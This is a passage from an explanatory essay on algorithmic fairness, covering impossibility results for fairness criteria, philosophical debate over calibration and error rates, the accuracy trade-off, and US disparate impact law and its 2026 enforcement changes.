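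Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to the Broward County scores with a cutoff of 0.54. They eliminated the difference in error rates between black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated. To do this, they had to change some people's scores at random, in ways that depended on each person's group. The new scores are correct on average but less accurate for individuals than the best available ones.

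They also simulated a lender, using survey data to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. Here they equalised only the chance that someone who could pay would be approved.

| | More educated applicants who could pay | Less educated applicants who could pay | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 80% approved | 66% approved | 0.517 |
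| Calibrated score with equal approval | 73% approved | 73% approved | 0.532 |
| Score without the sensitive information | 60% approved | 52% approved | 0.591 |

Equalising the approval rates raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Removing sensitive information, which lenders often do hoping to be fair, raised it by 14% and led to fewer approvals in both groups. So in this simulation, equalising the rates would have been better than removing the information, both for the lender and for applicants who could pay.

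### Changing how people behave

All these results take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) considers what happens if people change their behaviour because of the rule.

Imagine a city uses a tool to flag restaurants for breaking hygiene rules, and fines those it flags. Half of the restaurants in old buildings break the rules, compared with 30% in new buildings, because old kitchens cost more to keep clean. The city first makes the tool's error rates the same for both kinds of building, if necessary by adding randomness to its decisions. It then raises the fine for restaurants in old buildings until only 30% of them break the rules. The base rates now match, so the tool can have both equal error rates and predictive parity.

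The drawback is that a flag now has worse consequences for a restaurant in an old building. An innocent owner there is as likely to be flagged as one elsewhere, but she pays a larger fine. This violates a requirement that Penn and Patty call equal stakes. They found that it sometimes holds along with equal error rates and predictive parity, but not in general. They also note that governments already vary consequences in this way, for example when they scale a fine to someone's income.

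The result requires that people can choose the outcome and that they respond to incentives. This is plausible for hygiene or taxes, but much less so for a disease or for a borrower who defaults because she loses her job. Raising the penalty in those cases would mostly punish bad luck. The institution must also know how each group would respond and be allowed to set different penalties for different groups.

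### Longer lists of criteria

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of tests can settle whether a model is fair, even if the base rates are equal.

In their framework, a typical criterion compares the average of some quantity in two groups. Suppose everyone in one group of borrowers owes $10,000, while in another group half owe $5,000 and half owe $15,000. A test of average debt would show no difference, but a test of how widely debts vary would. Two groups can pass any number of such tests and still have data that differ in a way some further test would detect.

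This theorem supports a conclusion about fairness only if every difference between groups in the data could be a source of unfairness. Smola and Smola assume this, but many people would not. If the groups have the same average debt and the bank's model treats everyone's debts sensibly, it is not obviously unfair that one group's debts vary more. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof that no problem remains, but it doesn't show that a test the model failed on a longer list would matter.

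More tests still help. Smola and Smola show that, under assumptions about how smoothly the groups differ, the largest difference the tests could miss shrinks as the auditor adds tests, provided the auditor picks the most informative ones. They also consider removing information about group membership from the data before training. If base rates differ, removing it completely, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that helps predict the outcome. Removing part of it leaves some predictive power, but the trade-off between removing group information and keeping predictive power gets worse as the base rates move further apart.

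### Limits that don't come from base rates

In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) looks for conflicts that would arise even with a single fairness criterion. He compares groups by the ratio of their average losses, such as their shares of wrong predictions. A ratio reveals a disparity that a tolerance in percentage points can hide. The false positive rates of 8% and 3% differ by only five points, but the first is about 2.7 times the second.

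His simplest result concerns groups that are not equally easy to predict. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are salaried and half are self-employed. Even the best possible model is wrong about 5% of the salaried applicants and 20% of the self-employed, whose incomes are less regular, so its overall error rate is 12.5%. If the bank requires the same error rate in both groups, it has to make extra mistakes about salaried applicants, because no model can get below 20% for the self-employed. The overall error rate then rises to at least 20%.

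The theorem assumes that some mistakes are unavoidable, which is nearly always true of predictions about people. It does little to limit one type of mistake on its own, because the bank could eliminate wrongful refusals in both groups by refusing nobody. The bank could also ask for better data on self-employed applicants, such as several years of accounts. That might lower the 20%, since the limit depends on what the bank knows about people.

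Than also considers outcomes that a perfect model could predict without error. He proves that for any method of learning from limited data, there is some situation in which the expected ratio of the groups' costs is at least 1/4, after an adjustment for very small costs. He interprets this as showing that unequal performance is unavoidable, but the bound alone doesn't show that, because it permits a ratio of 1, which means equal costs. The more familiar reason for concern is that a small group supplies few examples, so a model may learn its patterns badly while doing well overall.

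A model can also be too simple to represent one group's patterns. If salaried applicants default more often as their debts rise, but self-employed applicants default mostly when their income swings from month to month, a model that uses only debts will keep making avoidable mistakes about the self-employed. More records of the same kind won't correct this, but adding income swings to the model might.

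## Whether the conflict between fairness criteria is a moral one

A court that can't satisfy two fairness criteria at once faces a moral dilemma only if fairness requires both, and the impossibility theorems don't show whether it does. Both criteria may matter, in which case the court has to give up something of value. But one may measure something other than fairness, such as which people happen to come before the court, or people may have confused two criteria that sound alike.

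People who understand the formulas still disagree about which fairness criteria matter, though others are confused about what the criteria require. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that both calibration and equal false positive rates can be described as "equal rates of people inaccurately predicted as high risk". The phrase can refer to a share of the people with high scores or to a share of the people who won't reoffend. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) is by a researcher who struggled to see why the criteria conflict, partly because he had misunderstood them.

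### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested the criteria on a case where nobody could object to the predictor. Forty people each receive a coin at random and then go at random to room A or room B. The coins differ in their chance of landing heads, and each is labeled with its true chance. Someone has to predict how each coin will land. The obvious method is to use the label as the person's score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. No method could do better, and this one ignores the room.

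Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |
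| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The scores are calibrated within groups, because 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and the same goes for every other score. But the method violates all ten of the other criteria Hedden lists, including demographic parity and predictive parity. Unequal base rates can't explain these violations, since half the people in each room get heads.

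He reasons that the method is perfectly fair, so a criterion it violates can't be necessary for fairness. By "fair" he means that it isn't unfair to anyone because of the group they belong to. He accepts that a violation might still be evidence of unfairness, and that a calibrated predictor might be unfair for other reasons.

### Replies to the coin case

Hedden acknowledges that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and don't influence how coins land. He also expects that real groups with equal base rates would usually have more similar spreads of risk than his two rooms. But one fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't always necessary for fairness.

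Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the case tells us little about most real predictions. Someone can find a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a court can't release a defendant a thousand times, so its software has to rely on what other people like him did. A car insurer could set a driver's price from her own record or from the accidents of other people her age. Viganò and colleagues think it is wrong, other things being equal, to judge her by how other people drive. Large enough benefits can justify doing so, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is also in proportion between groups, which might require equal error rates.

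This reply allows that fairness might require equal error rates but doesn't show that it does, and Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which criterion is right. The reply also works less well against a second version of Hedden's case, in which the predictions concern real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and only the room assignments are random. A bank's model learns from other borrowers. If chance put more of the borderline applicants in room B, the model would make more mistakes there, but it is hard to see how anyone would have been wronged because of their room.

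Defenders of equal error rates can also dispute what counts as an error. If the relevant fact about a person is the label on her coin rather than how the coin landed, then the method classified all forty people correctly and the error rates are zero in both rooms. Similarly, a defendant would be wrongly flagged only if he was unlikely to reoffend. But auditors could then no longer check the criterion against court records, because those records don't show how likely a person was to reoffend.

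Some philosophers doubt that calibration deserves special status among fairness criteria. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration makes the process unfairly biased. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, conclude that violating calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others, so an example from one setting may prove nothing about another.

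Calibration also guarantees less than it seems to, because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 100 applicants have a score of 0.3.

| Number who default | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| 40 and over | 5 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

A score of 30% is calibrated for men, for women and for both age groups, since 30% of the people with that score in each group default. But a man under 40 with this score has a 40% chance of defaulting, and a woman under 40 has a 20% chance. An auditor could keep dividing people into smaller groups, and only perfect predictions would be calibrated for every group she could define.

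A bank could use calibrated scores to hide discrimination. If it wanted to avoid lending to a minority, it could ignore income and debts and score people by neighbourhood alone. The scores might be calibrated for every race while reliable borrowers in poor neighbourhoods had no chance of a loan.

Weakening calibration doesn't remove the conflict with equal error rates. A criterion called base rate tracking requires only that the average scores of two groups differ by as much as their base rates do. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that it still can't hold together with equal error rates outside trivial cases. The reason resembles Kleinberg and colleagues' proof. If x and y, the average scores of people with and without the outcome, are the same in both groups, and the base rates are p₁ and p₂, the groups' average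 scores differ by

(p₁ − p₂)(x − y)

When the base rates differ, this equals p₁ − p₂ only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the predictions are perfect.

### What error rates depend on

The method made more mistakes in room B because the coins there were closer to 0.5. The statisticians Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel turn this into a general objection to comparing error rates. On their view, as Hedden describes it, a fair tool treats borderline cases the same, so the least risky person it flags in one group should be exactly as risky as the least risky person it flags in another. But error rates also depend on how many people in each group are far from the borderline.

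Consider a group of 1,000 defendants, 500 of whom would not reoffend. The tool wrongly flags 150 of those 500, a false positive rate of 30%. Now suppose the police arrest another 500 members of this group for trivial offences. None of them would reoffend, and the tool gives them all low scores. The false positive rate falls to 15%, although the tool still wrongly flags the same 150 people and the police have arrested 500 more.

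Goel warns in a talk abstract, reproduced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. He would usually prefer to treat similarly risky people the same way. That requires good estimates of risk, which arrest records may not provide.

### Whether a higher error rate is a complaint

Long argues that unequal false positive rates aren't unfair in themselves, using the example of a lecturer who marks papers from two sections of a course. Each paper deserves either an A or a B, and 80% of the Bs she gives are correct.

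| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that got a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, who is in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that this was four times as likely to happen to him as to a student in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, where a B is just as likely to be wrong. If the lecturer had marked section 1 more harshly and given 12 Bs, three of them wrong, the false positive rate there would still be only 15%, but Filbert should then prefer section 2. Long concludes that if an inequality gives nobody a reason to want to be in the other group, nobody can complain that it is unfair to their group.

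One in five Bs is wrong in both sections, but Filbert knows that he wrote an A paper, and 40% of the A papers in his section got a B. If the marks depend only on the papers, he would have got a B in section 1 too, and Long is right that he has no reason to want to move. In that case, the A papers in section 2 must have been harder to recognise than those in section 1, which might be chance. But suppose most students in section 2 were writing in a second language, and the lecturer mistook awkward English for weak argument. Those students would have a good complaint, even though her Bs were equally reliable in both sections.

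If unemployment predicts reoffending, a law-abiding defendant from a town with few jobs will look riskier than he is. Even if the court is making the best use of the evidence it has, people can disagree about whether he should suffer because that evidence is poor. This disagreement seems to be a moral one, and it can arise even when both sides understand the formulas.

Long's second argument is harder to answer. Suppose a county gives money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. With calibrated scores and one cutoff for everyone, black defendants would have the higher false positive rate, as they did with COMPAS. But a false positive here would mean getting money unnecessarily. To equalise the rates, the county would have to set a higher cutoff for black defendants, and some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk got money.

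Long suspects that equal error rates appeal to people because they resemble a fair lottery. If a court knew which defendants were harmless but could release only some of them, it should give each the same chance. But a court doesn't know who is harmless, so for each person it has to weigh the risk of detaining someone harmless against the risk of releasing someone dangerous. Long allows different cutoffs for different groups when mistakes harm one group more, and he thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for black defendants. A high false positive rate can also damage a whole community by removing many harmless people. In both cases the harm justifies different cutoffs, whatever the base rates are.

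### Belief and action

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) defends comparing error rates by separating what people should believe from what they should do. In one example, a mother finds a bat in the house and the doctor recommends rabies shots for her baby. The baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but untreated rabies is fatal. The doctor's belief depends on the evidence, while her decision also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Hellman thinks predictive parity is mainly about belief, because it lets people put the same confidence in a score without knowing a person's group. She compares error rates because fairness is usually about how people are treated.

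Her preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. The jurist William Blackstone weighed these two kinds of mistake when he said it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that applied his rule only to white defendants would plainly be discriminating. In ProPublica's data the ratio was about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white ones, which makes it look as if the county considered it worse to flag a harmless white defendant than a harmless black one.

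Hellman then concedes that this appearance is misleading, because the ratio also depends on whom the police arrest. She treats a difference in the ratio as a reason to investigate. The records may be biased, or they may be accurate and the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. For example, if people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts a prisoner's childhood abuse against him is relying on accurate information, but it is also using a wrong done to him as a reason to keep him in prison.

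Hellman and Long agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both deny that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, and both would take them as a sign that something may be wrong. They differ more about calibration. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for black ones, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8 or more. Long points out that she is in effect using a lower risk cutoff for black defendants. When people act on a score this way, a false belief about what it means leads directly to unequal treatment.

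### Prediction and allocation

Beigang (2022) argues in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* that the search for one correct criterion was a mistake. A system's predictions should not contain systematic errors about a particular group, and the decisions based on them should distribute benefits and burdens justly. There is no reason to expect one formula to cover both requirements.

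Suppose a clinic has a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. The clinic could double-book those patients' slots, so that they have to wait if they do turn up, or it could send them a taxi. The predictions are the same either way. If the model flags more people from poor neighbourhoods, double-booking makes them worse off and taxis make them better off, so nobody can judge the difference in how often the groups are flagged without knowing what the clinic does next.

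*On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz 2024) also separates the two stages, but an earlier version with the same title holds that fairness concerns only the consequences of decisions. Hedden mentions a possible counterexample. In 1995, the black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club when a woman, apparently believing he was an attendant, handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Some philosophers think such a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it.

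In practice the stages can be hard to separate. The health systems largely decided who would get extra care when they chose to predict patients' costs instead of their needs.

The two main criteria might also come from a single principle. One contribution to *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness Nov 2020* (2020) proposes that people who are alike in whatever justifies an inequality should have the same chance of a benefit, whichever group they belong to. If the benefit is a loan and repaying justifies getting one, people who would repay should have the same chance of approval in every group, which is part of equal error rates. If the benefit is instead a good outcome and the decision justifies differences in outcomes, people who received the same decision should have the same chance of a good outcome in every group, which is close to predictive parity. On this account, people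 who argue over the formulas may be disagreeing about what the benefit is.

### Beliefs about what the records show

The computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argued in 2016 that fairness criteria depend on beliefs about how well data reflect people's true qualities. They contrasted two beliefs, which they called "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal".

Suppose a university selects students by an exam, and applicants from one district average 70 while those from another average 60. Someone who believes the exam measures ability accurately will want to treat applicants with the same mark alike. Someone who believes the two groups are equally able, and that one district's schools account for the ten-point gap, may want to admit the same share of each group. These two people could have the same values and still reject each other's fairness criterion.

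Evidence can help here. The university could check whether students from the second district do better in their degrees than their exam marks predicted, though degree marks might be biased too. But "we're all equal" can also be a moral position. Someone may accept that worse schools left applicants less prepared and still think the university shouldn't hold this against them, in which case a study of how prepared the applicants are wouldn't change that person's mind.

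The computer scientist Reuben Binns made a related argument in 2020, that individual and group fairness conflict less than they appear to. Individual fairness depends on which people count as similar. If worse schools in one district lower its applicants' scores by ten points, an applicant from that district with a 65 is similar to one from the other district with a 75. Treating those two applicants alike satisfies individual fairness and also brings the districts' admission rates closer together. People who oppose the adjustment disagree about what the applicants deserve, and they would have the same objection if someone proposed it to achieve group fairness.

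### Changing more than the model

The theorems assume that the groups have different base rates, and they matter so much in court because a high score can put someone in jail. Ben Green argues that reformers should try to change both the difference in base rates and the consequences of a high score. He thinks the "impossibility of fairness" is a problem mainly for people who examine a decision procedure in isolation, and that a model can look fair by their standards while making oppression worse. He draws instead on theories of substantive equality, under which equality depends on people's actual social position as well as on whether the same rule applies to everyone.

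For bail, this could mean reducing inequalities, such as poor housing or heavier policing, that lead to different rates of rearrest. It could also mean changing what happens to defendants who are flagged. If they went home with a place in drug treatment, the county's false positive rates would still be unequal, but the errors would do much less harm.

Hedden gives similar practical advice, although he is defending predictors and Green is criticising the way people assess them. His analogy is a congestion charge, which is harder on poorer drivers. A city would do better to keep the charge and cut those drivers' taxes than to exempt them, because it would then reduce both traffic and inequality. He admits that a software company can't change taxes or policing. When nobody will make the better reform, adjusting a fair predictor to limit the damage may be the best remaining option.

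Philosophers have started to argue about how much weight such practical limits deserve. Otto Sahlgren was cautiously optimistic that fairness could be achieved in restricted local decisions. Erman, Furendal and Möller replied in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* that feasibility has an important but limited role, and Sahlgren answered them in *On Feasibility and Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). Limiting its role seems right, because a county with no money for drug treatment may have an excuse for not offering any, but the lack of money doesn't make it fair to jail people who needed treatment.

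### Whether fairness costs accuracy

People often assume that a fairer model must be less accurate, and in a narrow sense they are right. If the most accurate model violates a fairness criterion, a model that satisfies the criterion can at best match its accuracy on the same records, though those records may be wrong.

Suppose the supermarket chain has 100 male and 100 female candidates for promotion, and 40 of each would make good managers. In the past, its bosses promoted every man who would have made a good manager but only half of the women who would have.

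| | Accuracy against past promotions | Accuracy against who would be good |
|---|---|---|
| Model that picks 40 men and 20 women, like the bosses | 100% | 90% |
| Model that picks all 80 good candidates | 90% | 100% |

Choosing men and women equally lowers accuracy by ten percentage points when measured against the records, but raises it by ten when measured against who would do the job well. The chain can't see who would do the job well, so it needs independent evidence that its bosses overlooked good women. If the records were sound, choosing equally would really reduce accuracy.

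More information can sometimes improve both accuracy and fairness. Hellman gives the example of unstable housing, which might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones. A tool that ignores race has to give it the same weight for everybody, whereas one that includes race could use it only where it helps. (Developers often assume that the law forbids this, which she disputes.)

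In 2021 Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reported on real projects in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, where models helped to choose a limited number of people or cases for assistance. They adjusted the selection so that those who needed help had more equal chances of being chosen across groups. This substantially reduced the disparities, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

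That is not very surprising, because such adjustments mostly affect people near the cutoff. Suppose a programme can help 500 people, and staff make it fairer by replacing 30 people who have scores of 0.52 with 30 from another group who have scores of 0.50. On average, the programme will reach 0.6 fewer people who need help. The loss would be larger if the disparity were large or the scores fell steeply below the cutoff. Other criteria can also cause much larger losses, as equal overall error rates did for the bank with self-employed applicants. The projects are good evidence that a programme handing out help can be made fairer without losing much accuracy, but a court or a lender would have to test its own case.

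Accuracy and profit are also mainly the concerns of whoever makes the decision. Kasy (2024) complains in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of bias treat it as a departure from maximising profit. By that standard, a lender that turned away poor applicants purely because they were bad risks would be unbiased, however much this added to inequality. He wants researchers to measure how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both between and within groups. Reich and Vijaykumar's simulation measured what equal approval rates cost the lender. The kind of study Kasy wants would also measure how the loans affected borrowers, including those who later couldn't repay them.

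## Whether a fairness statistic answers a legal question

A judge has to decide whether a particular employer, lender or agency broke a particular law, not which fairness criterion matters. The answer usually depends on why someone made a decision, what effect it had, whether there was a good enough reason for that effect, and whether the person affected had a chance to object. A comparison of selection rates or error rates is useful evidence on some of these points, but software developers have sometimes mistaken it for the legal test.

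### Treatment and impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one of these groups more than others, without an adequate business reason. It doesn't require intent to discriminate.

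The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test, which excluded black workers at a higher rate than white workers. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the company still lost because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well.

Suppose the supermarket chain's 2,000 applicants are 1,200 men and 800 women, and its model picks 204 of the men (17%) and 96 of the women (12%) for interview. A rejected woman sues. Her case would go through three stages, which a Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), lays out:

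1. A disparity. She has to show that a particular practice, here the model, causes the difference. Pointing out that few of the chain's managers are women would not be enough.
2. A business justification. The chain has to show that the model is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. A less harmful alternative. If the chain succeeds, she can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

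Statistics matter most at the first stage, but someone still has to decide which people to compare. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of women who want to be firefighters in Brooklyn. A court could compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn, where they serve, or with all of New York City, where they come from. Some cases have failed because the plaintiff chose too broad a population.

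At the second stage, the chain can't rely only on how accurately its model predicts past promotions, because those promotions may not show who can do the job. This is again a question of construct validity, a term US hiring guidelines have used since 1978.

The third stage suits machine learning because developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but select different people. If one of them would have selected 14% of the women and performed just as well, the applicant has a strong argument. None of the group criteria covers the last two stages, so two employers with identical selection rates could get different verdicts.

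### Due process

The US Constitution also forbids the government to take someone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. This protects people only from public agencies, so it would not help the supermarket's applicants.

The leading case on how much process a person is due is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical reports and a questionnaire, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

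- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought medical reports were fairly reliable, and he could have a full hearing later and recover the missing payments. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before an agency cut off welfare, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on.

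The second factor sounds like an error rate, and the two sides in *Mathews* argued about one. Their figures for reversed decisions ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that people had kept appealing. The Court considered such figures relevant but said that bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure of whether a procedure is fair.

An agreed error rate would not have settled the case either. Suppose a state's software ends benefits for 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Hearings might catch 40 of those mistakes if the cause is outdated records, but only two if it is a faulty formula that the hearing officer also has to apply. The error rate is 5% either way, but hearings are much more useful when the records are at fault.

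### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact when an employer selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). "Adverse impact" is the Guidelines' term for disparate impact.

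For the supermarket, the ratio is 12% ÷ 17% = 0.71. This is below 0.8, so the agencies would generally have treated it as evidence.

The same paragraph has exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance.

| | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Could the gap be chance? |
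|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shop | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.60 | Easily |
| National chain | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,500 of 10,000 (45%) | 0.90 | Almost certainly not |

The shop fails the four-fifths test, but hiring one more woman would have brought its ratio to 0.8. The national chain passes, although a gap as large as its own would arise by chance less than once in a billion times. The agencies' official commentary, the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, describes the test as a rule of thumb and not a legal definition.

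Computer scientists turned it into a definition. In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues wrote that a dataset has disparate impact if

P(C = YES | X = 0) / P(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

where C is the decision and X = 1 marks the majority group. Watkins and colleagues trace what changed between the regulation and the formula:

- A low ratio was evidence that certain agencies would consider. In the formula, it is what disparate impact means.
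- The rule was about hiring, promotion and similar decisions. The formula covers any decision with a good and a bad outcome.
- The rule compared each race, sex or ethnic group. The formula divides people into two groups by any characteristic.
- The rule used the group with the highest rate as its standard. The formula uses the majority.

The last change can hide a disparity. Suppose an employer hires 50% of applicants from the majority, 60% from one minority and 45% from another. Under the rule, the third group's ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, which is evidence of adverse impact. Comparing that group with the majority instead gives 45 ÷ 50 = 0.9, which would not count as evidence under the rule.

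The result also depends on which outcome a developer counts. If a bank approves 98% of men and 96% of women, the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.98, which makes the two groups look almost equal. But the bank refuses 2% of men and 4% of women, so women are twice as likely to be turned away.

Watkins and colleagues looked at seven fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate such measures for developers. Six of them suggested the 80% threshold. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used it in a tutorial on medical spending, and Aequitas applied it to other measures, including false positive rates. Audit-AI's documentation called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC".

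The researchers counted at least 600,000 downloads as of February 2022, but more than half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the only toolkit that suggested no threshold and did not call its ratio disparate impact. Even so, one data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn looked in IBM's toolkit and used 80%. The toolkits may have changed since 2022.

Watkins and colleagues go too far when they say that the ratio is irrelevant to a court's finding. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court compared the pass rates on a fire department's promotion exams with the EEOC's 80% standard. On the captains' exam, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of black and Hispanic candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The Court accepted that this was enough to begin a disparate impact case, the only stage at which the ratio was relevant. It still held that the city had no strong basis for thinking it would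 lose, because the exams were related to the job and nobody had shown that the city had turned down an equally valid alternative.

### Deleting the column

An employer may try to avoid both kinds of discrimination by removing sex and race from its data. But other entries can still reveal them, as browsing histories did.

Suppose half of the applicants are women, and five details that might appear on an application are each twice as common among women as among men. If the details are otherwise unrelated, an application with all five is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times as likely to come from a woman as from a man, so the probability that a woman sent it is about 97%. If managers promoted fewer women in the past, anything more common among women will be associated with fewer promotions, and training will tend to count it against applicants even if the model never infers anyone's sex.

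Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained an experimental tool for rating job applicants on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers made it ignore the terms they had found, but couldn't be sure it wouldn't penalize others like them, and the company abandoned the project.

Deleting the column for sex can still matter in law, because a model that subtracts points for being a woman is an obvious case of disparate treatment. But deleting it doesn't prevent disparate impact, and it is no defence for an employer who chose a substitute, such as gaps in employment, to keep women out. An employer that keeps no record of applicants' sex also can't calculate selection rates for men and women, so it may not notice a disparity.

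### When the correction is discrimination

The supermarket could raise its ratio above 0.8 by replacing nine men on its shortlist with nine women. It would then interview 195 men (16.3%) and 105 women (13.1%), a ratio of 0.81. But those nine men would have lost their interviews because of their sex, and they could sue for disparate treatment.

The city in *Ricci* made a similar mistake when it threw out the exam results because it feared that black and Hispanic firefighters would sue. Firefighters who had done well on the exam then sued the city. The Court held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, and that the city could justify doing so only with strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact.

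Whether a correction is legal depends partly on when the employer uses the protected attribute. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or setting different cutoffs, by race or sex. That prohibits some of the most direct remedies in fairness research, at least where a model's score counts as a test. An employer could instead train several models, compare their selection rates by sex, and adopt one with a smaller gap. That model would apply the same rule to everybody. *Ricci* did not rule this out, because the Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to make it fair to people of every race.

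The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view in its opinion of June 9, 2026, which holds that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reading, choosing the model with the smaller gap could be illegal too. Yet the opinion keeps the third stage of a disparate impact case, in which a plaintiff has to identify an equally effective practice with less impact. For a hiring model, that requires comparing alternatives by race or sex.

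### US enforcement in late 2026

The opinion's main conclusion is that the EEOC's Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid liability. It would also make each stage of a case harder for plaintiffs, who would need strong proof that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that their alternative works as well and costs no more. Employers would only have to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and the opinion presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are job-related. The Guidelines had called for much more evidence from employers, including at least 34 items of "essential" documentation for one type of validation study.

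According to the opinion, disparate impact is properly a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. That is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where Duke Power lost despite a finding that it had not intended to discriminate. The opinion's answer is that the risk of intentional discrimination was serious. The company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The argument has some support in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case where the Supreme Court read a voting rights law in much the same way. But the Court in *Griggs* said Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

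On the older reading, the supermarket chain must show that its model picks people who can do the job, because its selection rates are 17% and 12%. On the newer reading, those rates are some evidence of what the chain intended, and almost any sensible business reason outweighs them.

Several federal agencies have moved in the same direction:

- The government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, though it still requires hiring practices to be job-related. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* gives July 31 as the date this took effect.
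- The Education Department rescinded its own disparate impact rule in July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported.
- The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August. Its reasons, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, were that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.
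- The EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on July 6, as the National Law Review noted. It planned to finish withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, in November, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

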